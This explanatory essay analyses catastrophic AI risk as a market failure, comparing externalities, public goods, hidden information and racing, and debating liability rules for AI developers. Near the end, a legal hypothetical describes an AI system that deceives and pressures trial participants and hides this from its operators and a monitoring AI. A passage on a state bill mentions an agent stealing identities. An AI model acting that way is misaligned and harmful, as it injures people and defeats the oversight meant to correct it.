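# Which market failure is catastrophic AI risk? Harm to others, public goods, hidden information and racing, and the remedy each calls for

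## Four explanations for why developers take too much risk

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that an AI system causes harm so large that no firm or insurer could pay for it, up to human extinction. Much of this risk depends on a few developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They decide how fast to build these models, how long to test them and when to release them.

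Many economists and lawyers who study these choices think that developers accept more risk than is good for society, but they disagree about why. Some point out that a developer does not pay for the harm it might do to other people. Some stress that safety research also helps rivals who put no money into it, so every developer does too little of it. Others think the problem is that outsiders cannot see how safe a system is, or that competition keeps each developer from slowing down unless its rivals do too. Each explanation calls for a different remedy: liability for harm, public money for research, disclosure, or enforceable agreements to slow down.

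Not every economist accepts the premise. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects to the economist Daron Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI systems to safe domains. Gans argues that such limits would stifle experimentation, and that society can learn to manage AI's risks as they appear, much as it has learned to live with people's failings. This argument is reasonable for harm from which a society can recover, but weaker for catastrophic risk, where nobody could pay for the harm afterwards and, in the worst case, nobody would be left to learn from it.

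### Five terms from economics

A *market failure* occurs when self-interested choices in a market leave total welfare lower than it could be. This can happen without anyone being stupid or malicious, because each party may be choosing sensibly given what it pays, what it knows and what it expects the others to do.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision or deal that produced it. Factory smoke is a common harmful example, and to *internalise* it is to make the factory bear the cost that would otherwise fall on its neighbours. The law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), applied the term to training and deploying advanced AI, which puts third parties at risk without any transaction that accounts for their losses.

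A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Street lighting and published methods for making AI systems safer are examples. Markets supply too few public goods because people can benefit from them without paying, which economists call free-riding.

An *information asymmetry* exists when one party to a decision knows something relevant that another does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not. The buyer therefore offers the price of an average car, which gives the owners of good cars little reason to sell.

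A *coordination failure* is a situation in which each party would be better off if they all acted differently, but no one gains by changing alone or can trust the others to change. When the front rows at a stadium stand up, everyone behind them has to stand to see. They would all see just as well if everyone sat down, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the field.

### One decision with several explanations

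Suppose a developer has finished training a model and can either release it now or spend three more months testing it. The delay would cost the developer $2 billion. The testing would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%. The disaster would destroy the developer, which is worth $100 billion, and do $1 trillion of harm to other people. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), so $1 trillion corresponds to about 100,000 deaths.

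Cutting the chance of loss by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to the developer, which stands to lose $100 billion, and $11 billion to society, which stands to lose $1.1 trillion in all. The delay would leave society $9 billion better off but the developer $1 billion worse off, so the developer releases now. If anything, these figures understate the gap. *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026) puts the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI in the quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, far more than the trillions that investors have at stake.

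The table changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Developer's gain from delay | Developer's cost of delay | Does it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | $2 billion | No |
| A regulator charges it $10 billion for the risk unless it delays | $11 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Customers can verify the extra safety and pay $1.5 billion more for it | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
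| Rivals delay too | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |

The $10 billion charge is 1 percent of the $1 trillion of harm to others, and it makes the developer's gain from waiting equal to society's. Any charge above $1 billion would change this decision, but a charge that small would lead to the wrong decision in closer cases. If the delay cost $8 billion, it would still be worthwhile for society, but a developer facing a charge of only $2 billion would refuse it. The charge would also be hard to collect, since the disaster would destroy the developer and leave a court very little to seize.

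Customers would pay the extra $1.5 billion for a safer model if they could tell which model was safer. They pay nothing extra now because any developer can claim to have tested thoroughly. If customers had test results they could trust, the developer would choose not to release early, but only by a narrow margin. Customers pay for their own safety, and most of the people at risk are not customers. If the premium were only $0.5 billion, the developer would release early even if everyone had perfect information.

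In the last row, rivals wait too, so the developer no longer loses the $1.5 billion of business they would have taken in the meantime. Its cost of waiting falls to $0.5 billion, from postponing revenue for three months. Rivals in the same position would make the same calculation, so all of them could prefer a general delay and still release early. But if a developer could win an extra $1 billion of business by releasing while the others waited, it would do so, and a promise to wait would be worth little without some way to enforce it.

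The public goods explanation is that developers fail to fund safety work that would benefit them all. Suppose a new safety technique costs $3 billion to develop and is worth $1 billion to each of four developers, all of whom can copy it once it exists. The technique is worth $4 billion to them together, more than it costs, but a developer that funded it alone would lose $2 billion, so none does. They could split the cost and pay $0.75 billion each, but each would do better by refusing to pay and copying the result. If one refused, the other three would have to pay $1 billion each, which is all the technique is worth to them, and the deal would probably collapse. A government could solve the problem by paying the $3 billion.

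Someone who sees the first developer release early and sees that nobody funds the technique cannot tell which explanation is right. In the example, all of them are true. The developer ignores $10 billion of expected harm, its customers cannot verify its claims, and its rivals will not wait. Releasing early is worth only $1 billion more to the developer than delaying, so fixing any one of these problems is enough to make it delay.

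Changing one number can change which remedies work. If the developer is worth $40 billion instead of $100 billion, its private gain from the delay is $0.4 billion. It then releases early even if every rival waits, because waiting still costs $0.5 billion. It also releases early when customers offer their $1.5 billion, because the total gain of $1.9 billion is less than the $2 billion cost. Of the three changes in the table, only the charge makes the developer wait. The diagnosis therefore depends on quantities that outsiders rarely know, especially how much a developer believes it would lose in a disaster.

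Developers' public statements fit more than one of these explanations. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call (Millar 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*). *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) describes the proposal as one to coordinate a slowdown. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills 2026), industry insiders say the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. We would expect people caught in a coordination failure to say these things. But a developer that cared nothing for harm to others could also call for a general slowdown, since it gives up nothing by doing so until someone proposes a binding limit.

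### Where the explanations overlap

The categories overlap. A public good is a positive externality that many people share. In the example, the developer that funds the safety technique keeps $1 billion of its value, and the other $3 billion goes to three firms that took no part in the decision. A race is partly a negative externality that the racers impose on each other, because when one developer releases early, its rivals lose more by waiting.

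Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model a race this way in *The AI Layoff Trap*, though their subject is jobs, not catastrophe. In their model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings in wages. The workers it lays off spend less, and most of that loss falls on other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for firms as a group, even when all of them foresee the result. A tax on automation restores the outcome the firms would have chosen together. Someone who called this a coordination failure would more naturally propose an agreement, which in the model would aim at the same outcome.

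Other writers combine these explanations in a sentence or two. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, blamed "privatized profits but socialized harms" and added that each developer's recklessness threatens everyone who works for the others. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) connects free-riding to racing by treating robustness to shocks as a public good whose costs fall on whoever slows down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that one serious accident could destroy public trust in the whole industry. This gives developers a reason to police each other, but they distrust one another, antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and credible promises are hard to make.

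Harm to others also persists partly because of the other failures. In principle, the people at risk could pay the developer to wait, a deal economists call Coasean bargaining. Waiting costs the developer a net $1 billion and spares the public $10 billion of expected harm, so any payment between those sums would leave both sides better off and remove the externality. But $10 billion spread over eight billion people is $1.25 each, and nobody will organise a negotiation over $1.25. Free-riding also blocks the deal, because everyone can leave the paying to someone else. So does hidden information, because no member of the public can check whether the developer spent the three months on testing.

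For policy, it matters whether the loss falls on rival developers or on the public. Rivals are few and could in principle strike a deal among themselves, but the deal would suit developers. In the example, each developer gains $1 billion from a one-point cut in risk. They would agree to a joint delay that cost each of them $0.5 billion, but would reject a longer one that cost each of them $5 billion for one further point. If the public gained $10 billion from that further point for every developer that waited, society would want the longer delay too. Ending the race would therefore not make developers account for the public's losses.

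There may not even be a deal that would benefit all the racers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) sets out two conditions under which racing leaves them all worse off. Catastrophe has to be likely and severe enough to outweigh the prize for coming first, and the racers have to take that risk into account when they decide. If either condition fails, the racers are getting what they want, as the $40 billion developer does, and the loss falls on everybody else.

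### Who puts which failure first

*The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) ranks harm to third parties first, as "the primary market failure", because developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable AI while people who have no say carry most of the risk. Weil therefore wants liability at the centre of AI policy. The public-good problem in safety research comes second, with prizes, subsidies and philanthropy as its remedies. Weil also acknowledges that a winner-take-all race may distort decisions in ways that neither problem fully explains. Weil returns to the limits of liability in the magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, and expects developers to underinvest in safety research even if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. In the example of the safety technique, suppose that full liability raised its value from $1 billion to $2.5 billion for each of the four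 developers. The technique would then be worth $10 billion to them together, but no developer would spend $3 billion on it alone.

Other papers give different explanations. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that AI safety is a public good. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes AI risk as a failure to measure and reduce the private costs of AI and to price its externalities. It calls for standardised disclosure so that insurers, auditors, buyers and investors can price them. Formal models of racing, such as *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, treat competition as the cause, because adding firms shifts more resources from safety to speed.

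The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the obstacles to managing AI risk into gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. It does not rank the failures, and it covers both harm to third parties and competition under market failures. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and when the victims are outsiders, such as people whom an AI system depicts in intimate images without their consent. Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice. Bengio and colleagues also doubt whether existing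 liability law suits AI, because several companies share responsibility for a finished product and it is hard to trace harm to a particular design decision.

This arrangement differs from Weil's in two ways. First, it counts racing between developers as a market failure, and its coordination category covers slow legislation, the dependence of many industries on a few models, and rules that vary from country to country. Second, Weil attributes weak investment in safety research to how easily the research can be copied, while Bengio and colleagues attribute it to harm falling on third parties. These explanations can be tested in principle. If harm to third parties were the whole reason, developers who had to pay for harm would start funding the research themselves, whereas if copying matters too, many would still wait for a rival to do it.

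The broadest account comes from Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, in a lecture of May 2026, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh's subject is extinction risk in general, from engineered pandemics as well as AI, and the starting point is an inequality:

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

Here M is the effort put into reducing the risk. MSB, the marginal social benefit, is what everyone together gains from a little more effort, and MPB, the marginal private benefit, is what the party making the effort gains. In the delay example, MSB is $11 billion and MPB is $1 billion. Leigh names five forces that widen this gap.

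The first explanation is an externality across generations. People not yet born have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, so no Coasean deal with them is possible. Leigh acknowledges that this externality counts only for those who give moral weight to people who do not yet exist. But Leigh also cites versions of Jones's model that justify spending 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk even with no weight on future generations.

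The second force is free-riding between countries, because human survival is a global public good. The third is what Leigh calls an innovation externality. Capability brings its owner profit or strategic advantage, while much of the value of defensive work goes to rivals and later generations. This mechanism combines harm to others with the public goods problem.

Leigh's last two forces lie outside the usual four explanations. One is uncertainty about the risk. An information asymmetry requires that somebody knows the answer, and nobody may know it when the danger has no track record. Suppose the developer in the example believes that three months of testing would cut the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, when the true figure is a full point. Even if it counted every dollar of harm to others as its own, it would expect testing to bring a gain of $1.1 billion, less than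 the $2 billion cost, so it would release now. Neither liability nor publishing what the developer knows would correct this error. Only better science or a regulator with a better estimate would.

The other force is political. Voters notice the taxes and delays needed to prevent a disaster more readily than they notice that it was prevented, so governments favour visible rescue over prevention. This affects every remedy, because each needs a government to write the liability rule, fund the research, compel the disclosure or enforce the agreement.

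## Harm to others as the failure, and liability as the remedy

The case for putting harm to others first rests on a standard result in economics about how much care people take when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a developer spends x on care, such as testing and safeguards. Let p(x) be the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, but by less with each extra dollar. An accident costs the developer L and other people H.

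The developer minimises x + p(x)L, its spending on care plus its own expected loss. It therefore adds care until the last dollar cuts that expected loss by exactly one dollar:

1 = −p′(x) × L

Here −p′(x) is the fall in the chance of an accident that the last dollar buys. Society wants the developer to continue until the last dollar cuts everyone's expected loss by one dollar:

1 = −p′(x) × (L + H)

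Because society's loss (L + H) is larger than the developer's (L), further care is still worthwhile for society after it stops being worthwhile for the developer.

Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down a payment network. The shutdown does $4 billion of harm to other people, which the developer could pay for, and costs the developer $1 billion in lost business. Each round of safety testing costs $30 million.

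| Round of testing | Chance of accident | Fall in developer's expected loss | Fall in everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% to 6% | $40 million | $200 million |
| Second | 6% to 4% | $20 million | $100 million |
| Third | 4% to 3% | $10 million | $50 million |
| Fourth | 3% to 2.5% | $5 million | $25 million |

Without liability, the developer stops after one round of testing, because the second costs $30 million and saves it only $20 million. Three rounds would be best for society. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused whether or not reasonable care was taken, adds the $4 billion to the developer's own loss. The developer then bases its decision on the last column and tests three times. The two extra rounds cost $60 million and prevent $150 million of expected loss, a net gain of $90 million.

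A court only has to measure the harm after an accident and collect damages, so nobody in government has to know how many rounds are worthwhile.

### Bargaining, taxes and lawsuits

Liability is one of three standard ways to internalise a cost. Another is Coasean bargaining, in which the parties negotiate a deal, and it could work if a single bank would bear the whole $4 billion loss. Two more rounds of testing would reduce the bank's expected losses by $120 million and cost the developer a net $30 million, so the bank could pay for the testing and still come out ahead. If the loss were spread across billions of strangers, each with little at stake, they could not organise such a deal.

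Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that customers who suffer harm can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, which gives the developer some reason to protect them. Bystanders lack this leverage because they have no dealings with the developer.

A tax works without negotiation. The early twentieth-century economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging people for the harm their activities do to others. A tax suits climate change because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government can count tonnes and charge for each. Lawsuits are a poor remedy for climate change because nobody can trace a flood to one company's emissions.

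Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, told the AXRP podcast that both conditions are reversed for AI. The harm will often come from a specific system, so the victim knows whom to sue. But there is no uniform unit to tax, like a tonne of carbon, because two models of the same size can carry very different risks. In the example, a flat tax of $120 million on each new model would match the expected harm to others after three rounds of testing. A developer that stopped after one round would pay the same tax while exposing others to $240 million of expected harm. The tax might discourage the developer from releasing a model at all, but it would give the developer no reason to test more.

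A better tax would fall as the risk fell, but the regulator would have to distinguish a 6% chance of an accident from a 3% chance before anything had gone wrong. Weil doubts that anyone can do this yet. A court has an easier job because it rules after a particular system has failed. This is a good reason to prefer liability for accidents that a developer can pay for.

Liability depends on victims finding out what hurt them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of someone whose bank password is stolen with an AI system's help and who may never learn that AI was involved. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can log how people use it, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can run a copy and harm becomes even harder to trace. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan,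 in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that liability can therefore push a developer towards publishing the weights, even when that is more dangerous, because victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used.

### Strict liability or negligence

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, usually applies a negligence rule, under which a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability, under which a defendant must pay for injuries however careful it was, is the exception in American law and applies mainly to activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous. Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger.

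With a perfectly informed court, both rules would produce the same amount of care. Suppose the court treats three rounds of testing as reasonable. A developer that tests three times spends $90 million and expects $30 million in losses of its own, for a total of $120 million. If it stops at two, it has to pay for any accident, and its total expected cost is $260 million. So it tests three times, just as it would under strict liability.

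Weil thinks courts in practice examine too few of a defendant's choices. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking only whether the developer used well-established safety practices. If only two rounds of testing were established practice, the developer would stop at two, because a third would cost $30 million and save it $10 million.

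The difference matters most for precautions that nobody has invented yet. As Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), no one knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, so developers need a reason to look for new methods as well as apply existing ones. Strict liability gives them that reason, because any method that prevents harm also reduces the damages they owe.

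*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on how developers manage risk, points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. The claim that negligence rewards only established precautions is therefore too strong. In 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs did not carry radios. A court could treat a neglected AI safety technique in the same way. Weil's argument does hold for techniques that do not yet exist, because a court could not easily blame a developer for failing to use them.

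A court could blame the developer for releasing the model at all. Suppose the model in the example would earn $200 million before testing costs. Three rounds of testing and everyone's expected losses after them total $240 million, so releasing the model would leave society $40 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer bears the full $240 million and does not release the model. Under negligence, it bears only $120 million and releases the model, unless it expects a court to find the release itself negligent.

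Weil doubts that courts would do so, but Ramakrishnan thinks they could. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that was hit out of the ground and struck someone, one judge said that if cricket could not be played somewhere without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Those sued have instead said that they took reasonable precautions.

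These precedents suggest that negligence liability can deter plainly reckless releases. But a drug that no one should take is an extreme case, and a jury is less likely to condemn a release that leaves society only slightly worse off. Strict liability works better in close cases, because the plaintiff doesn't have to persuade a jury that the developer made the wrong choice.

Weil's other objection is that causation is hard to prove. A victim who shows that a developer tested too little must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the model works. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed this requirement before. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for instance, courts often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

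### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Strict liability can also stop a release that would have been good for society. Suppose the model would bring other people $100 million of benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as medical advice that spares them a hospital stay. Releasing it would then make society $60 million better off. Under strict liability, the developer still compares its $200 million of revenue with $240 million of costs and keeps the model back. Under negligence, it releases the model, because a court that counted the benefits would find the release reasonable.

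Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it does without paying it for all the good. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, which people use in so many ways, than for a narrow tool such as a self-driving car. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Few people would want to make the developer pay, and a developer that expected to pay might make the model a worse teacher. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, or reduced their supply, although they did far more good than harm.

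Weil replies that the government should pay for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Excusing developers from paying for harm is a poor substitute, because it subsidises dangerous projects along with useful ones. In the example, with a $100 million subsidy the developer would receive $300 million against costs of $240 million, and would release the model.

But a developer also makes thousands of smaller decisions about what its model should do. Suppose it must decide whether to let the model answer detailed questions about software flaws. Answering would earn the developer $2 million and help other people secure their systems, a benefit worth $30 million to them. It would also help criminals do $10 million of expected harm. Society would gain $22 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose $8 million. A subsidy for releasing the model wouldn't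 change the decision, since the developer receives it either way. The government would have to pay at least $8 million for this kind of answer in particular, and work out similar payments for many others.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create such a detailed scheme or that officials could run it well. For everyday uses, this is a convincing reply to Weil. A court applying negligence has to weigh the same benefits, but only to decide whether they justify the risk in the cases before it. Courts make mistakes too, and Ramakrishnan accepts that fear of lawsuits could make developers overcautious even under negligence.

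The reply is weaker for very dangerous abilities. If answering a certain kind of question about viruses carried $1 billion of expected harm, a developer would be right to refuse, even if answering also brought $30 million of benefits to other people. This suggests a compromise, with strict liability for a short list of dangerous abilities and negligence for everything else. Ramakrishnan objects that the list would be hard to write. A model that can attack a power grid unaided seems to belong on it, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, does too. Publishing a model with such skills might even help defenders more than attackers. This problem is serious for computer security but less so for biology, where Ramakrishnan grants that the ability to design new pathogens could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous.

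Weil and Ramakrishnan are closer on models that misbehave by themselves. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases such as an AI agent stealing people's identities after a user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The developer would have to pay if a person would be liable for the same conduct and neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan would instead let a jury infer negligence from the misbehaviour itself, so the victim would not need other evidence of carelessness. The developer could still try to show it had been careful. Ramakrishnan would also have courts extend the duty of care to some purely financial and emotional harm, because negligence law often gives victims of such harm no claim.

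### How much of the work tort law should do

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They think it can fill the gap until governments regulate AI, and then supplement regulation. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency. But if they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation over liability. Tort law develops slowly, since cases take years and most settle before a judgment. Judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to decide AI cases, and some harms never reach court or are too large for a developer to pay for.

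Weil's answer to the last point, punitive damages after near misses, has its own problems. On ordinary harm, Weil argues that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation would hinder innovation at least as much as liability would. Regulators have to estimate the risks too, but earlier and with less information than the developers have. In the example, a regulator could order three rounds of testing. If it ordered two by mistake, society would lose $20 million, and if it ordered four, $5 million. Such small errors cost little, but regulation would do much worse than liability if the regulator ordered the wrong sort of testing altogether, which is more likely when nobody knows what makes a model safe.

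Weil answers the complaint that tort law is slow by arguing that legislatures can write the liability rules in advance. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so the rules can affect their behavior before the first verdict. This is true, but it makes liability depend on legislation, as regulation does. Weil has also written that it would be a mistake to count on Congress to regulate AI, given its record on technology. Much would then depend on the states, whose laws Congress could override.

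Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that the developer that most underestimates the danger will be the most eager to go ahead. Liability cannot correct this mistake before an accident, just as it could not correct the developer's underestimate of what three months of testing would achieve. Weil would require developers to buy insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also has to judge the risk.

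Ramakrishnan now relies less on tort law. In a September 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed safety regulation might be premature and proposed building on tort law instead. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought rules requiring developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance were urgently needed, because highly dangerous abilities had begun to emerge. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence liability, but as one part of a larger system.

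### Harm that liability misses even when the developer can pay

Some harm is spread too thinly for any one victim to sue over. If the $4 billion loss fell on 40 million people, each would lose $100, less than the cost of hiring a lawyer. Victims can sometimes sue as a group, but if only a quarter of the harm led to payments, an accident would cost the developer $2 billion in all, and the developer would stop after two rounds of testing instead of three. Other harm gives nobody a claim. AI-written propaganda, for example, may influence an election without injuring any particular person in a way a court would recognise.

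Liability also has a gap when harm comes through a long causal chain, as it can when developers race. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model from which Chinese developers learn enough to catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care, and releases a system that hurts someone. The victim can sue OpenAI but has no realistic claim against Meta, even though Meta's decision made the accident more likely. Liability can therefore make each developer pay for its own accidents without discouraging it from making its rivals' accidents more likely.

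Foreign developers may also be out of reach, because a court can order a foreign company to pay but may be unable to collect if the company has few assets in the country. Strict rules in one country could also drive developers to another. Weil thinks treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments would help, but concedes that one between the United States and China may not be feasible.

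Governments are even harder to influence through liability. The law often protects them from lawsuits, and officials care more about political consequences than about damages that taxpayers will pay. Liability would lose most of its effect if a government took over the leading developers. Making a developer pay for the harm caused by a model that a foreign government stole would also help little if no private company could have prevented the theft. Weil accepts that some direct regulation and government help with security may be necessary.

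### The law in late 2026

American law is closer to Ramakrishnan's position than to Weil's. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Product liability, which is stricter in some respects, might also apply, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would be a larger step. An activity qualifies under one influential legal test only if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil argues that training the most advanced models is clearly uncommon, but expects a dispute over whether the risk is large enough. Ramakrishnan adds that such training will become more common as other developers catch up, which would weaken the case for strict liability.

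The first lawsuits are mostly about harm to chatbot users. Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it along with four others. Some suits involve harm to outsiders, such as one over a woman whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. But these cases are little guide to how courts would treat an accident that hurt thousands of strangers, and those that settle create no precedent.

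States have made modest changes. California no longer allows defendants to escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and it lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California and New York also require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Breaking these rules could help a victim prove negligence, but the rules do not make developers strictly liable.

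Congress has considered both expanding liability and limiting state regulation of AI. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules modelled on product liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat later proposed making it easier for victims to sue. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group told Roll Call that it did too little (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

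Lawsuits based on ordinary negligence law would probably survive that draft, because negligence law does not target AI. A state law that made AI developers strictly liable might not survive. Weil therefore wants any federal AI law to explicitly preserve tort claims.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a term from negligence law, not strict liability. Eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. They plan bills on independent testing and may clarify when companies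 are responsible for harm, but *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions no specific bill. Some proposals elsewhere would instead shield developers from lawsuits if they meet certain standards.

The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for deaths, injuries, property damage and lost data caused by a defective product, even if it was not careless. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims may be able to sue its importer or its representative in Europe, which partly solves the problem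 of foreign developers.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's own law.

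The directive that survived is less strict than the rule Weil wants. Victims still have to prove a defect, and only individuals, not companies, can claim. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could cover some of the unpredictable failures for which Weil most wants developers to pay.

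## Harm too large to pay for: insurance, near misses and charges in advance

Economists call a developer *judgment-proof* when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The standard analysis is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest.

Suppose a developer has assets A, and an accident with probability p would do harm H to other people. Under strict liability, the developer's expected payment is

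p × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. The table applies this to a developer with $100 billion and a 1% chance of an accident.

| Harm to others | Most a court can collect | Developer's expected payment | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
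| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 trillion |

Once the harm passes $100 billion, the developer's expected payment stays at $1 billion, no matter how much greater the harm is. Disasters on this scale have happened without AI. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

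A judgment-proof firm takes too little care and may also take up activities it should avoid. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

Shavell finds that when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, negligence gives it more reason to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose criminals could use a developer's model to do $1 trillion of harm to other people without damaging the developer. Three months of testing would cost $2 billion and cut the chance of this from 3% to 2%. Under strict liability, a developer with $100 billion would expect to pay $3 billion without testing and $2 billion with it. Testing saves it less than the testing costs, so it skips the testing.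 Under negligence, if a court would consider the testing reasonable, a developer that tests avoids the whole $3 billion, so it tests. This counts against Weil's preference for strict liability in such cases. But a developer with only $50 billion would expect to pay $1.5 billion, which is less than the cost of testing, so it would skip the testing under either rule.

Neither rule affects a developer that would be destroyed by a disaster it caused, like the one choosing between releasing a model now and waiting three months. It would lose its $100 billion whatever a court decided, so the threat of damages adds no further deterrent. After an extinction there would be no court and nobody to sue. The proposed remedies therefore either collect money before the catastrophe or find someone else who can pay.

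### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make the developer pay after a *near miss*, an accident whose harm the developer can pay for but which shows that a catastrophe was possible. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, to cover the expected harm from the catastrophe that did not happen.

In Weil's example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot recruit enough people honestly. It tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its operators and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, at $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The operators could not have been confident beforehand that the system would misbehave in a drug trial and not somewhere far more dangerous. Suppose the jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe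 costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 plaintiffs would then receive $20 million in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 for the harm itself.

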